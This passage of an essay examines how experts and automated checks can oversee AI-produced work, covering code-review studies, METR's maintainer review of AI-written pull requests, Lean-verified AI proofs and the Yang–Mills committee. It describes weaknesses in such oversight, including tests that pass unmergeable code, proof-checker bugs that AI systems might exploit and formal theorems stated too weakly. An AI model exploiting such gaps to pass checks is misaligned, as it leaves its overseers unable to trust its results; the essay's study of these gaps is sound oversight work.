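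Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to everything would have scored well. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) deals with this by including an unaltered copy of each paper and planting only four errors in each altered copy. Even then, an objection to the unaltered copy might be correct, since published papers contain real mistakes.

Planted errors themselves need to be checked. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) examined 40 of its planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be genuine, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. Planted errors may also be too easy to find. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), AI reviewers did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had inserted. Human raters found that 34% of a sample of those contradictions did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences, which may have made them easier to spot.

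The kind of error planted also affects what the test measures. A flipped sign in an equation tests care and mathematical skill, so an outsider may catch it as readily as an insider. To test knowledge of a software project, someone could plant a change that looks reasonable but repeats an approach the maintainers rejected years ago. An insider has to write that test, but could do it in an afternoon and use it to screen many candidates.

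An overseer can also assess people without testing them in advance. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes having experts check selected answers afterwards, so that they spend time only on work people have already judged. It also describes a statistical method, expectation maximisation, that needs no established answers. The method estimates the right answers from everyone's responses, scores each person against those estimates, and repeats both steps with the new scores until the results settle.

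Expectation maximisation needs several people to judge the same items, and Kim and colleagues rarely found even a second reader for a book. It also rates people as accurate when they make the same mistakes, so it would have rated the short-story workers, who missed the same errors, as excellent.

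## What familiarity with the code adds to a review

Software projects have long kept records of code review, in which developers on the same project examine each other's changes before the changes enter the project. Yang, Gao and colleagues describe the usual steps in *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*: a developer submits a change, reviewers comment on it, and the developer revises it or replies. Once the reviewers approve, the developer merges the change into the main code. Review tools such as GitHub and Gerrit store the comments and revisions, so researchers can look up how often a reviewer had worked with a file before and compare that with how the review went.

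### Repeat reviewers at Microsoft

The strongest evidence that familiarity helps comes from a 2015 study at Microsoft, done long before AI wrote much code. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird examined about 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews across Azure, Bing, Exchange, Office and Visual Studio.

The researchers interviewed seven developers to find out what makes a comment useful, and had them rate 145 comments on their own changes. The developers called 69% of them useful or somewhat useful. They valued comments that pointed out bugs or cases where the code would fail, and most gave some credit for remarks about naming or indentation. They saw little use in false alarms, praise, or questions reviewers asked to understand the code.

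The researchers labelled another 844 comments by the same standards and trained a classifier on the combined set. The most important factor in its predictions was whether the code's author later changed the code within one line of the comment, followed by the comment's final status in the review tool, such as "resolved" or "won't fix". The classifier mislabelled 16.6% of comments in testing. When five developers labelled 125 comments they had received, they agreed with 91 of the 105 that the classifier had labelled useful.

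Overall, it classified 65.5% of the comments as useful. Depending on the project, the share was 32% to 37% among reviewers who had never reviewed the file before and 65% to 71% among those who had. The share rose until a reviewer had about five earlier reviews of the file, then levelled off between 70% and 80%. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, put the Microsoft average at 33% for a reviewer new to that part of the code and about 67% by the third review.

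Having changed the file before made less difference. It raised the share of useful comments by 11 percentage points in Bing but only one in Exchange, and people who had changed a file ten times did no better than those who had changed it once. Bosu and colleagues suggest that many teams let newcomers review code before changing it, so most people who had changed a file had already reviewed it.

If these figures are right, reviewers get to know a single file quickly, learning most of what matters in three to five reviews. Meanwhile, the programmer who wrote the change has to spend time answering their questions and dealing with false alarms. But these reviewers all worked for the company, and 76% of the comments came from the programmer's own team, so even someone reviewing a file for the first time often knew the product. An outsider would probably need more reviews to learn as much.

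### What the Microsoft figures leave out

The measure of usefulness depends on the change author's ratings or on what the author did next, which creates several problems. Questions usually count as useless, and people who are new to a file have more to ask, so some of the gap reflects reviewers asking questions because they knew they were still learning. Authors may also give in more readily to someone who has reviewed the file many times, whether or not that person is right. And a reviewer whose first comments were no help may not be invited again, in which case average usefulness would rise with experience even if nobody learned anything.

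Another result from the same study is hard to reconcile with the 33%. In four of the five projects, the share of new employees' comments that were useful rose over their first year, from 60–62% to 66–70%. New employees must be reviewing most files for the first time, so their share should start well below 60%. Perhaps they kept getting the same few files and became familiar with them within weeks. If not, the low figure for first-time reviewers must partly reflect something other than unfamiliarity.

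The share of useful comments also doesn't measure what a reviewer missed. Someone who makes one good remark and overlooks ten bugs scores 100%. According to Czerwonka and colleagues, only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half were about how easy the code would be to maintain.

The measure would work even less well for AI-written changes, because an AI agent that follows every suggestion would make every comment look useful, including the bad ones.

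### No link in an open-source project

Eight years later, Bosu co-wrote a study that reached a different conclusion. For *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers*, Turzo and Bosu (2023) randomly sampled 2,500 review comments from Nova, a project of the open-source community OpenDev. They labelled each comment by hand, again counting it as useful if the code's author acknowledged it, acted on it or put it off. They also sorted the comments by type, such as logical errors, documentation or naming.

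To distinguish a serious bug report from a remark about spacing, the researchers asked OpenDev developers to rate sample comments of each type, and 160 gave usable answers. A useful comment scored the average rating for its type, out of 5, and a useless one scored 0. Useful comments about validation, such as a missing check for bad input, scored 4.50, while those about the code's visual layout scored 2.71.

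The number of times the reviewer had reviewed the file before was not significantly linked to this score. A tenfold increase in earlier reviews was associated with a rise of 0.02 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). This is evidence against an effect as large as the one at Microsoft, where first-time reviewers were half as useful as others. A gap that size in Nova would have lowered first-time reviewers' average score by about 1.5 points, and the estimate would probably have been well above 0.09. The share of the file's lines that the reviewer had written made no significant difference either.

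Reviewers with more experience of the project as a whole tended to write better comments. Those who had submitted more code to Nova scored higher and raised fewer false alarms relative to real functional defects. The more of a file a reviewer had written, the more likely their comments were to report functional defects rather than offer general discussion. The study suggests that broad knowledge of a project matters more than a record of reviewing one file.

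All of these links were weak, and the model explained very little of the variation between comments (R² = 0.026). This may be partly because the scoring gives every useful comment of the same type the same value. A reviewer who knew the file well might have made a much better point about validation than a newcomer did, but both comments would have scored 4.50.

### Security defects that reviewers missed

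To learn whether familiarity helps people notice faults, researchers need cases in which reviewers missed them. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They searched the review records for security terms and confirmed 516 reviews in which somebody had caught a security defect. They then traced defects discovered later to the changes that had introduced them, and found 374 reviews in which reviewers had let those changes through. Comparing groups with different outcomes like this is called a case-control study, a design common in medicine.

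Reviewers who had taken part in a larger share of the file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch the defect (odds ratio 1.83). Having written more of the file made no significant difference. Reviewers who had done more reviews across the whole project, however, were more likely to miss defects. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may have been tired or hurried, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach the skills that security requires. If workload is the cause, sending more work to the best-informed reviewers could make them miss more defects.

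The caught and missed defects also differed in kind. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which a reviewer can recognise from a line or two, but only 3 of the 65 cases in which a program used a resource after releasing it and 9 of the 81 in which it failed to check its input properly. Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to miss defects that require them to run the code or understand a larger part of it.

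Knowledge of the project ought to help most here, so it is discouraging that reviewers missed so many of these defects. However, the percentages are not true detection rates, because the caught and missed defects came from different sources. The search for caught defects used words such as "race" and "strcpy", the name of a dangerous function, so it would have found those types easily. The missed defects came from the project's bug tracker, which contains only problems that somebody eventually found and reported.

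### Why the studies disagree

| | Microsoft | Nova | Chromium OS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of a good review | Author found the comment useful | The same, weighted by type of comment | Reviewer caught a security defect |
| Reviewer had reviewed the file before | Much better | No significant link | Better |
| Reviewer had written or changed the file | Somewhat better | No significant link | No significant link |
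| Reviewer and author often reviewed each other | Not studied | Slightly worse | Better |
| Reviewer had more general experience | Better during the first year | Better with more coding | Worse with more reviewing |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers compared reviewers. The Microsoft figures are simple averages for people who had reviewed a file before and people who hadn't. In the Nova study, Turzo and Bosu held other factors constant, including how much code the reviewer had contributed. If people who know a file also tend to know the whole project, the difference between the simple averages reflects both kinds of knowledge.

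The reviewers also got their work in different ways. In Nova, authors can invite reviewers, but people with the necessary access can also choose changes to review. Someone who volunteers to review an unfamiliar file probably has a reason to think they can contribute, while an employee who gets one from a colleague may not, and may ask more questions.

Studies of mutual reviewing have led to opposite advice. Paul and colleagues recommend encouraging pairs of developers to review each other's work, because each learns where the other tends to make mistakes. Turzo and Bosu recommend discouraging frequent pairings, because in Nova those reviews contained more discussion, documentation remarks and false alarms relative to reports of functional defects. Both could be right if knowing a colleague's weaknesses helps with rare, serious defects while everyday comments become more trivial. The drop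 in Nova was tiny, at 0.04 points for ten times as many mutual reviews, so it is a poor reason to separate people who work well together. However, frequent mutual reviewing can also be a sign of collusion.

The Chromium OS measure is the most relevant to overseeing AI, because a missed fault usually does more harm than a useless comment. That study gives some support to choosing people who have reviewed the same code before, but none of the three studies supports choosing people just because they wrote a lot of the file.

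### Maintainers judge AI-written changes

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review code that AI had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects (METR, 2026). A model writes a change to solve each problem, and an automated grader runs tests on it. AI companies often cited the share of solutions that passed, and METR wanted to know whether the projects would have accepted those solutions.

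Four active maintainers took part, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. METR recruited them by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests that addressed 95 of the benchmark's problems. The models were GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

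The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged years earlier. METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI. This matters because maintainers sometimes close a pull request because it looks AI-generated, as *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) documents. METR acknowledges that the maintainers could still have guessed from the style of the code, or remembered a change their project had merged.

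Maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it stood when the problem was current. They either accepted the change or asked for revisions, gave a main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge. They saw the same problem several times, with solutions from different models, but this did not seem to make them stricter or more lenient.

About half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among maintainers. Across all the problems, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate with this adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. These gaps imply that, on average, the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and satisfied a maintainer on about 23% before the adjustment, or about a third after it.

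Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem, had bugs or broke other code. Others worked but were too long, badly written or against the project's standards. The reasons for failure changed as models improved. Claude 4 Opus passed the maintainers' review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer of its changes failed the tests and more were rejected only for code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

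METR also estimated the gap in task length. Judged by the automated tests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded half the time on problems that take a person about 50 minutes, but that length fell to about 8 minutes when the maintainers judged its work. These estimates are rough because the benchmark contains few very short or very long tasks, but the difference is large.

The tests rarely rejected work that a maintainer would have accepted. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and METR found only one problem on which the tests had rejected a valid solution. This supports saving maintainers' time by letting tests throw out bad changes and having maintainers review only what remains. But the sample was small and not random, and other benchmarks have worse tests. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five software engineers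 examined each suspect task in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. They judged 34% of the benchmark's tasks to be broken. In some, the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed.

### Testing the allowance for noise

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although their projects had merged all of them. METR treats this 68% as the best score that any work could realistically get and divides the other results by it, so a model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets a reported score of 50%.

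This calculation assumes that maintainers sometimes turn down good changes but never accept bad ones. Suppose a maintainer accepts a change that deserves merging with probability a, and one that doesn't with probability b. If the maintainer accepts a share r of all changes, then the share g that deserves merging is

g = (r − b)/(a − b).

METR's method sets a to 68% and b to zero. According to the averages above, the maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. The table shows how the estimate for these changes depends on the assumptions.

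| Assumption | Share of test-passing AI changes that deserve merging |
|---|---|
| No allowance for noise | 40% |
| METR's method (a = 68%, b = 0) | 58% |
| Maintainers also accept 10% of bad changes | 51% |
| Maintainers also accept 20% of bad changes | 41% |
| Maintainers accept only 54% of good changes, and no bad ones | 73% |
| Maintainers accept 80% of good changes, and no bad ones | 49% |

The baseline rests on just 47 changes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Even in the case most favourable to the models, more than a quarter of the changes that passed the tests did not deserve merging, so the main finding holds, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

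Nobody knows the value of b, because METR had no changes that were known to be bad but looked acceptable. It is probably above zero, given how many security defects the Chromium OS reviewers missed. Planting a few faulty changes among the others would have let METR estimate it.

The human-written changes aren't a perfect baseline either. A project's requirements can become stricter over the years, so a maintainer may be right to reject a change that a predecessor accepted. In that case, the 32% rejection rate isn't all noise, and dividing by 68% makes the AI changes look better than they are by today's standards. But a maintainer may also have approved an old change because they recognised it, which would make the baseline too high and the models' adjusted scores too low.

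People and models also worked under different conditions. The human-written changes were final versions, often revised after comments from reviewers, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Better instructions or a round of revision might have fixed many of the problems, especially problems of style.

The reviews were not fully realistic. The problems were old, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks that normally run on each change, although they knew the changes had passed tests. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The human-written changes averaged only about 17 lines, so the results may not apply to large pieces of work. The newest model tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025, which is very old by late 2026 standards.

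### Newer models and written criteria

The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers from 36 open-source projects created 150 tasks and wrote down what a solution would need for them to merge it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Tests check some of the criteria, and a language model judges others, such as whether the code is readable.

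In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks in the FrontierCode benchmark. By October, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra 53.3% on a revised version, FrontierCode 1.1. On version 2.0, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, the two models scored 45.5% and 42.8%, respectively.

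Newer models have clearly become better at writing code that maintainers would accept, but still fall well short of the maintainers' criteria on hard tasks. The scores don't show whether the gap that METR found has narrowed, because they are weighted averages of many criteria, not shares of changes accepted, and the tasks are harder than those in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the rules have also changed, so that a run now scores zero if the model looked up a solution online.

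Written criteria take a long time to produce. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for the original 150. Cognition can use the criteria to grade any number of models without asking the maintainers again, much as researchers can reuse test claims about a novel. This may be worthwhile for an organisation that wants to compare models, but it makes no sense for a single pull request, which a maintainer could review directly in a fraction of the time.

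### What maintainers notice that tests do not

One FrontierCode task shows a kind of fault that tests can't detect. Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. When a warning was several lines long, its code sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to the screen. The output was exactly what the task required. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen. Under the maintainer's criteria, this was a reason to reject the change.

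A test checks what the code does now, while a maintainer also thinks about who will change it next and what could go wrong then. Maintainers also know which conventions the project follows and which parts of the code depend on the part under review. However, a good programmer new to the project might have noticed the problem with the warnings too. Such a programmer might also have noticed the changes in METR's study that were too long or did not solve the problem.

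The study therefore shows that review by maintainers adds a lot to testing, but it doesn't show how much of that comes from knowing the project, because METR had no comparison group of skilled outsiders. METR's own staff reviewed AI-written code in an earlier study, but the results aren't comparable because the changes were much larger and came from only one model. Researchers could settle the question by giving the same unlabelled changes to maintainers and to equally skilled programmers from elsewhere, and seeing which faults only the maintainers catch. Until then, the Microsoft, Nova and Chromium OS studies are better evidence about familiarity itself, and they suggest that its benefit varies a lot between settings.

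### How far to trust one maintainer

METR could not measure how often two maintainers agree on the same change, because the two from scikit-learn split their project's changes between them at random and the other projects had one maintainer each. The 68% compares a maintainer's verdict today with the project's decision years ago, so it mixes differences between people with changes in the project's standards and the loss of whatever discussion took place at the time.

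The gap between tests and maintainers also varied by project: 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The pytest tests may have been weaker, the project's standards may have been higher, or the one pytest maintainer may have been strict. With a single reviewer per project, there's no way to tell.

Adding reviewers would help only moderately. If each maintainer has a 68% chance of accepting a good change and they make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of three would accept a good change 76% of the time, and a majority vote of five 81%. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because maintainers of the same project share many standards and habits.

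An easier solution may be to ask maintainers how close a change is to being fit to merge. When they estimated this for the human-written changes, the average was about 90%, and roughly 85% of the changes scored at least 80%. The maintainers evidently thought most of these changes were nearly good enough, even when they asked for revisions. A yes-or-no verdict hides this, because a request to rename a variable counts the same as a serious bug.

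An overseer who has only one maintainer should therefore ask for a verdict, a rating and a list of specific faults. The overseer can send the faults back to the AI to fix, and get a second opinion if the maintainer rejects a change for reasons that sound like personal taste. An approval comes with no list of faults, so it needs a different safeguard, such as planting errors to see whether the maintainer catches them.

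## Splitting the check of AI-written proofs between software and mathematicians

If mathematicians write a proof as code, a program called a proof assistant can check every step, which gives a stronger guarantee than software tests do. The best-known proof assistant, Lean, dates from 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean relieves a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

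In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain that a small trusted program, the kernel, checks proofs, so their source doesn't have to be trustworthy. The kernel should reject an invalid step however an AI system found the proof, even if nobody can read the code. But the kernel can have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a recent bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. Sceptics worry that there are more, and that AI systems will exploit them.

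Even running the check can be difficult. When Anthropic's AI produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, the company asked the post's author to look at it. His computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't vouch for anything until he saw the code compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Once the code compiles, nobody has to check the argument line by line. People still have to check whether the code proves the theorem in the paper and uses the usual definitions, whether the result is new, and whether the paper credits earlier work.

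### Whether the theorem is the right one

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts these lines as a meaningful statement, though no valid proof of it can exist.

A mistake that makes a theorem false therefore shows up when the proof fails, but one that makes it too easy does not. If the code stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for exponents divisible by 4, a case Fermat himself could prove, Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think it established the whole theorem.

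The amount of code a person must read to rule this out varies enormously. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. By the next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, had expressed full confidence in it, according to News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026). It probably helped that Mathlib, which experts check carefully, already contained a short statement of the hypothesis, because a mathematician who reads Lean can understand that statement in minutes without specializing in the problem.

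The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, is much harder to state. Mathlib lacks some of the necessary definitions, and one proposed statement relies on more than 10,000 additional lines of code. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the crucial definitions. A person checking the statement can skip the other 98% of the code, but reading those 5,600 lines would still take 28 hours at an assumed 200 lines an hour.

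The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all those definitions. It gives Axiom's successful proof of the theorem as the best evidence that they are correct. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If the code defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would usually be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a definition loose enough to admit extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof is no evidence against that kind of mistake.

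### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI estimated each result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code.

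OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing a set of 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code. A complete Lean version of the argument would have failed at the wrong sign, so people need not spend time looking for this sort of error.

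OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). It repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and replaced an outdated citation. OpenAI withdrew three of the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, which is less than 1%, but the true error rate could be much higher because mathematicians can't have read many of them carefully in a single day. Since one error led to all three withdrawals, specialists should probably start with the results that others depend on.

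The manuscripts with Lean code also need checking. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have believed that Lean had checked the whole conjecture.

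Noticing this takes someone who can read Lean and compare it with the paper, but not necessarily a specialist in the conjecture. A month after the release, nobody had done such comparisons systematically, although the post's author had no reason to expect failures. *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that a test of nine papers found no errors. This is only weakly reassuring, because even if one paper in ten had an error, nine papers chosen at random would all be error-free 39% of the time.

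### The Yang–Mills committee

Some statements do need a specialist. Physicists use Yang–Mills theories to describe the strong and weak nuclear forces, but nobody had proved that such a quantum theory exists in a mathematically exact sense until an OpenAI model did so for the pure theory, which contains the carriers of a force but no matter. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, OpenAI called its new manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

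David Gross chaired the five-member Yang–Mills committee, and the other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Few people could have known the subject better beforehand. Gross shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in physics for a discovery about the theory of the strong force, and Jaffe wrote the official description of the Yang–Mills prize problem with the physicist Edward Witten.

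On 3 November the committee was still checking the Lean proof. It was comparing the proof's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones, and the code with the informal argument (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). The 1,147-page written proof would come out after the code, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. By 25 November, a month after OpenAI's announcement, the committee had checked and reported on the first submission.

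Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee then wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

A theorem would be too weak if, for example, it established only that some quantum theory satisfying the usual axioms exists. Mathematicians have known for decades that very simple theories, with no forces at all, satisfy such axioms. A reader has to know what distinguishes Yang–Mills theory from the alternatives to notice the gap, because checking the steps would not reveal it. A strong mathematician from another field might have found it eventually, but would first have had to learn much of what the committee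 already knew.

### New results and proper credit

Lean accepts a valid proof whether it is original or copied from an old paper. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found existing solutions in the literature, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

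Bloom could have cleared this up in a minute if anyone had asked him before the announcement. But the model had found papers he didn't know about, even though he ran the list. Searching the literature with AI and then asking the person who knows the list would probably work better than doing either alone.

Credit is harder to check than novelty, because the main ideas behind a new result can still come from someone else. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which its construction rests. Someone without their background could have asked an AI system for similar papers and received a useful list, but the list would not have shown which papers the construction depends on. To work that out, a reader has to understand the construction and the earlier papers well enough to recognise an idea in different notation, and has to know which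 steps everyone in the field regards as routine.

So an outsider might have found some of the missing citations, but probably couldn't have told how much the omissions mattered. Researchers could test this by giving the manuscript and a good search tool to mathematicians from other fields, then comparing their lists of missing citations with the committee's.

A human author normally does part of this work, since someone who has spent years on a proof usually knows where its ideas came from, but AI removes that safeguard. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, warns that people can now produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years and expects 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or more without new rules. It will limit each author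 to five papers, name the authors and require a video, so that people have to take responsibility for work they can explain. It will also publish all submissions, which allows reviewers to use AI without breaking confidentiality.

Mathematicians had already accused OpenAI of research misconduct over earlier papers in August 2026. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI took responsibility for the results' correctness and met the standards expected of human mathematicians, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). A proof checker can help show that the results are correct, but not that OpenAI met those standards.

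### What the specialists have at stake

The people best able to judge a proof have often worked on the same problem. Physicists and mathematicians who have spent their careers on Yang–Mills theory may want the problem solved, or may wish they had solved it themselves. A finding that earlier work deserves more credit can also benefit them or their colleagues. That is a reason to publish the evidence for the finding, though it doesn't make the finding wrong.

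OpenAI also chose its own examiners. They still criticised its theorem and citations, but a company could choose a more compliant group next time. The committee offered to assess other researchers' work on the problem while holding a proof that those researchers couldn't read. After complaints from mathematicians, Douglas and colleagues conceded that the group applying a policy on delays shouldn't also set it. They released the rest of OpenAI's material on 25 November, marked as unassessed.

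Some specialists have ties to the AI companies, and others oppose working with them. The physicist Andreas Karch, who regularly uses OpenAI's models to check his papers, gets an expensive subscription from the company for free. A group of professional mathematicians responded to the 722 manuscripts by urging colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, and 金融界 reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, reposted the group's statement. If critics refuse to take part, the remaining reviewers will tend to be those who like the company most.

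Proof checkers limit the damage a biased specialist can do. With a Lean proof, the specialist can't dismiss a valid proof by calling a step doubtful, or approve one with an invalid step. Other mathematicians can also verify many of the specialist's other objections. If the specialist says that an idea came from a particular paper, they can read that paper, which is much easier than finding it. They can also rerun a stronger formal test. But if the specialist doesn't mention a missing citation, nobody else has anything to verify, so it would help to ask a second specialist who favours a different approach to the problem.

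### Work that has no proof checker

Theoretical physicists rarely have formal proofs, but they can check many calculations by repeating them. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 problems that other physicists had solved but not published. Each would take a leading specialist about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to solve nearly 90% of them. When the researchers gave the model the official solutions to the problems it seemed to have missed and asked where it had gone wrong, it found subtle errors in those solutions. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

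This implies that nearly one in ten of the answers the specialists had worked out themselves was wrong. Karch, who wrote one of them, now has the model check one of his old papers every day, and it finds something to comment on in almost every paper. Insiders are evidently not a reliable standard for long calculations, and an overseer shouldn't spend their time on work that a model can do more accurately.

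Other questions in physics have no such check. In quantum gravity, AI can produce consistent theories that no existing experiment could test, according to 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). The number of new papers in high-energy theory has grown by about 30% in a year, after two decades in which annual growth never exceeded 8%. Specialists have to judge which of these theories are worth pursuing, and software can do little of that work for them.

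In fields without a proof checker, prior knowledge of the field saves a smaller share of the work of judging a manuscript, and the same few insiders can judge far fewer manuscripts. Suppose a stranger needs 200 hours to learn a field, and judging one manuscript then takes 100 hours by hand or 20 hours if software has checked the steps. For a single manuscript, an insider needs 67% less time than the stranger without the software and 91% less with it. An insider can also judge five manuscripts with the software in the time that one takes without it.

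Some of the committee's methods would still work there. It compared OpenAI's announcements with what OpenAI had shown, and wrote its own tests instead of relying on the company's. A maintainer can do the same before an AI agent rewrites part of a project, by writing down what the new code must do and which earlier decisions it must be consistent with. Tests can then cover some of those requirements.

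In a field like history, software can do even less. It can confirm that every quotation in an AI-written account of an archive appears in the document cited, but a historian who knows the archive still has to judge each inference from the quotations to the conclusions. In mathematics, Lean can check the inferences.

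## Which people and which work are left out

An overseer who relies on insiders hears only from people who came to know the material and then agreed to judge it. Both steps can depend on what those people think of it. Readers who dislike a novel may never finish it, and some users rate a product only when it annoys them. This causes selection bias, error that arises because the people or items observed differ systematically from the rest. Some work gets no insider's judgment because nobody knows the material, and AI systems now produce a lot of it.

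### When the decision to respond depends on the verdict

Let y be a person's verdict, with 1 for satisfied and 0 for dissatisfied, and let r be the chance that this person responds. The average verdict among those who respond differs from the average among everyone by

Cov(r, y)/E[r].

E[r] is the average chance of responding. The covariance, Cov(r, y), is positive if satisfied people respond more often and negative if they respond less often. The formula holds because each person counts towards the observed average in proportion to r, which makes that average E[ry]/E[r]. Subtracting the true average, E[y], leaves Cov(r, y)/E[r].

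Suppose half of a product's 1,000 users are satisfied, and 15% of satisfied users respond, compared with 5% of the rest. The overseer receives replies from 75 satisfied and 25 dissatisfied users and concludes that 75% are satisfied, which is 25 percentage points too high. This error equals the covariance between responding and being satisfied (0.075 − 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.025) divided by the average response rate (0.10).

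A larger sample doesn't correct the error. With a million users the estimate is still 75%, but the margin of error is tiny, so the wrong figure looks more certain. Doubling both response rates doesn't help either, because the error here depends only on their ratio.

When few people respond, even a small difference in response rates can distort the results. Suppose half of users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are 0.6 percentage points more likely to respond. Measured satisfaction will be 0.25 percentage points too low if 60% of users respond, but 25 points too low if only 0.6% do.

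### Who rates AI output

People rarely rate AI output. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 developers who used an AI chat tool for nine weeks. They clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 2% of conversations.

The researchers also estimated satisfaction from the wording of users' next messages. This covered far more conversations, about 67%, but left out every one in which the user wrote only once. Some of those users got what they needed and others gave up, and this method can't distinguish the two groups.

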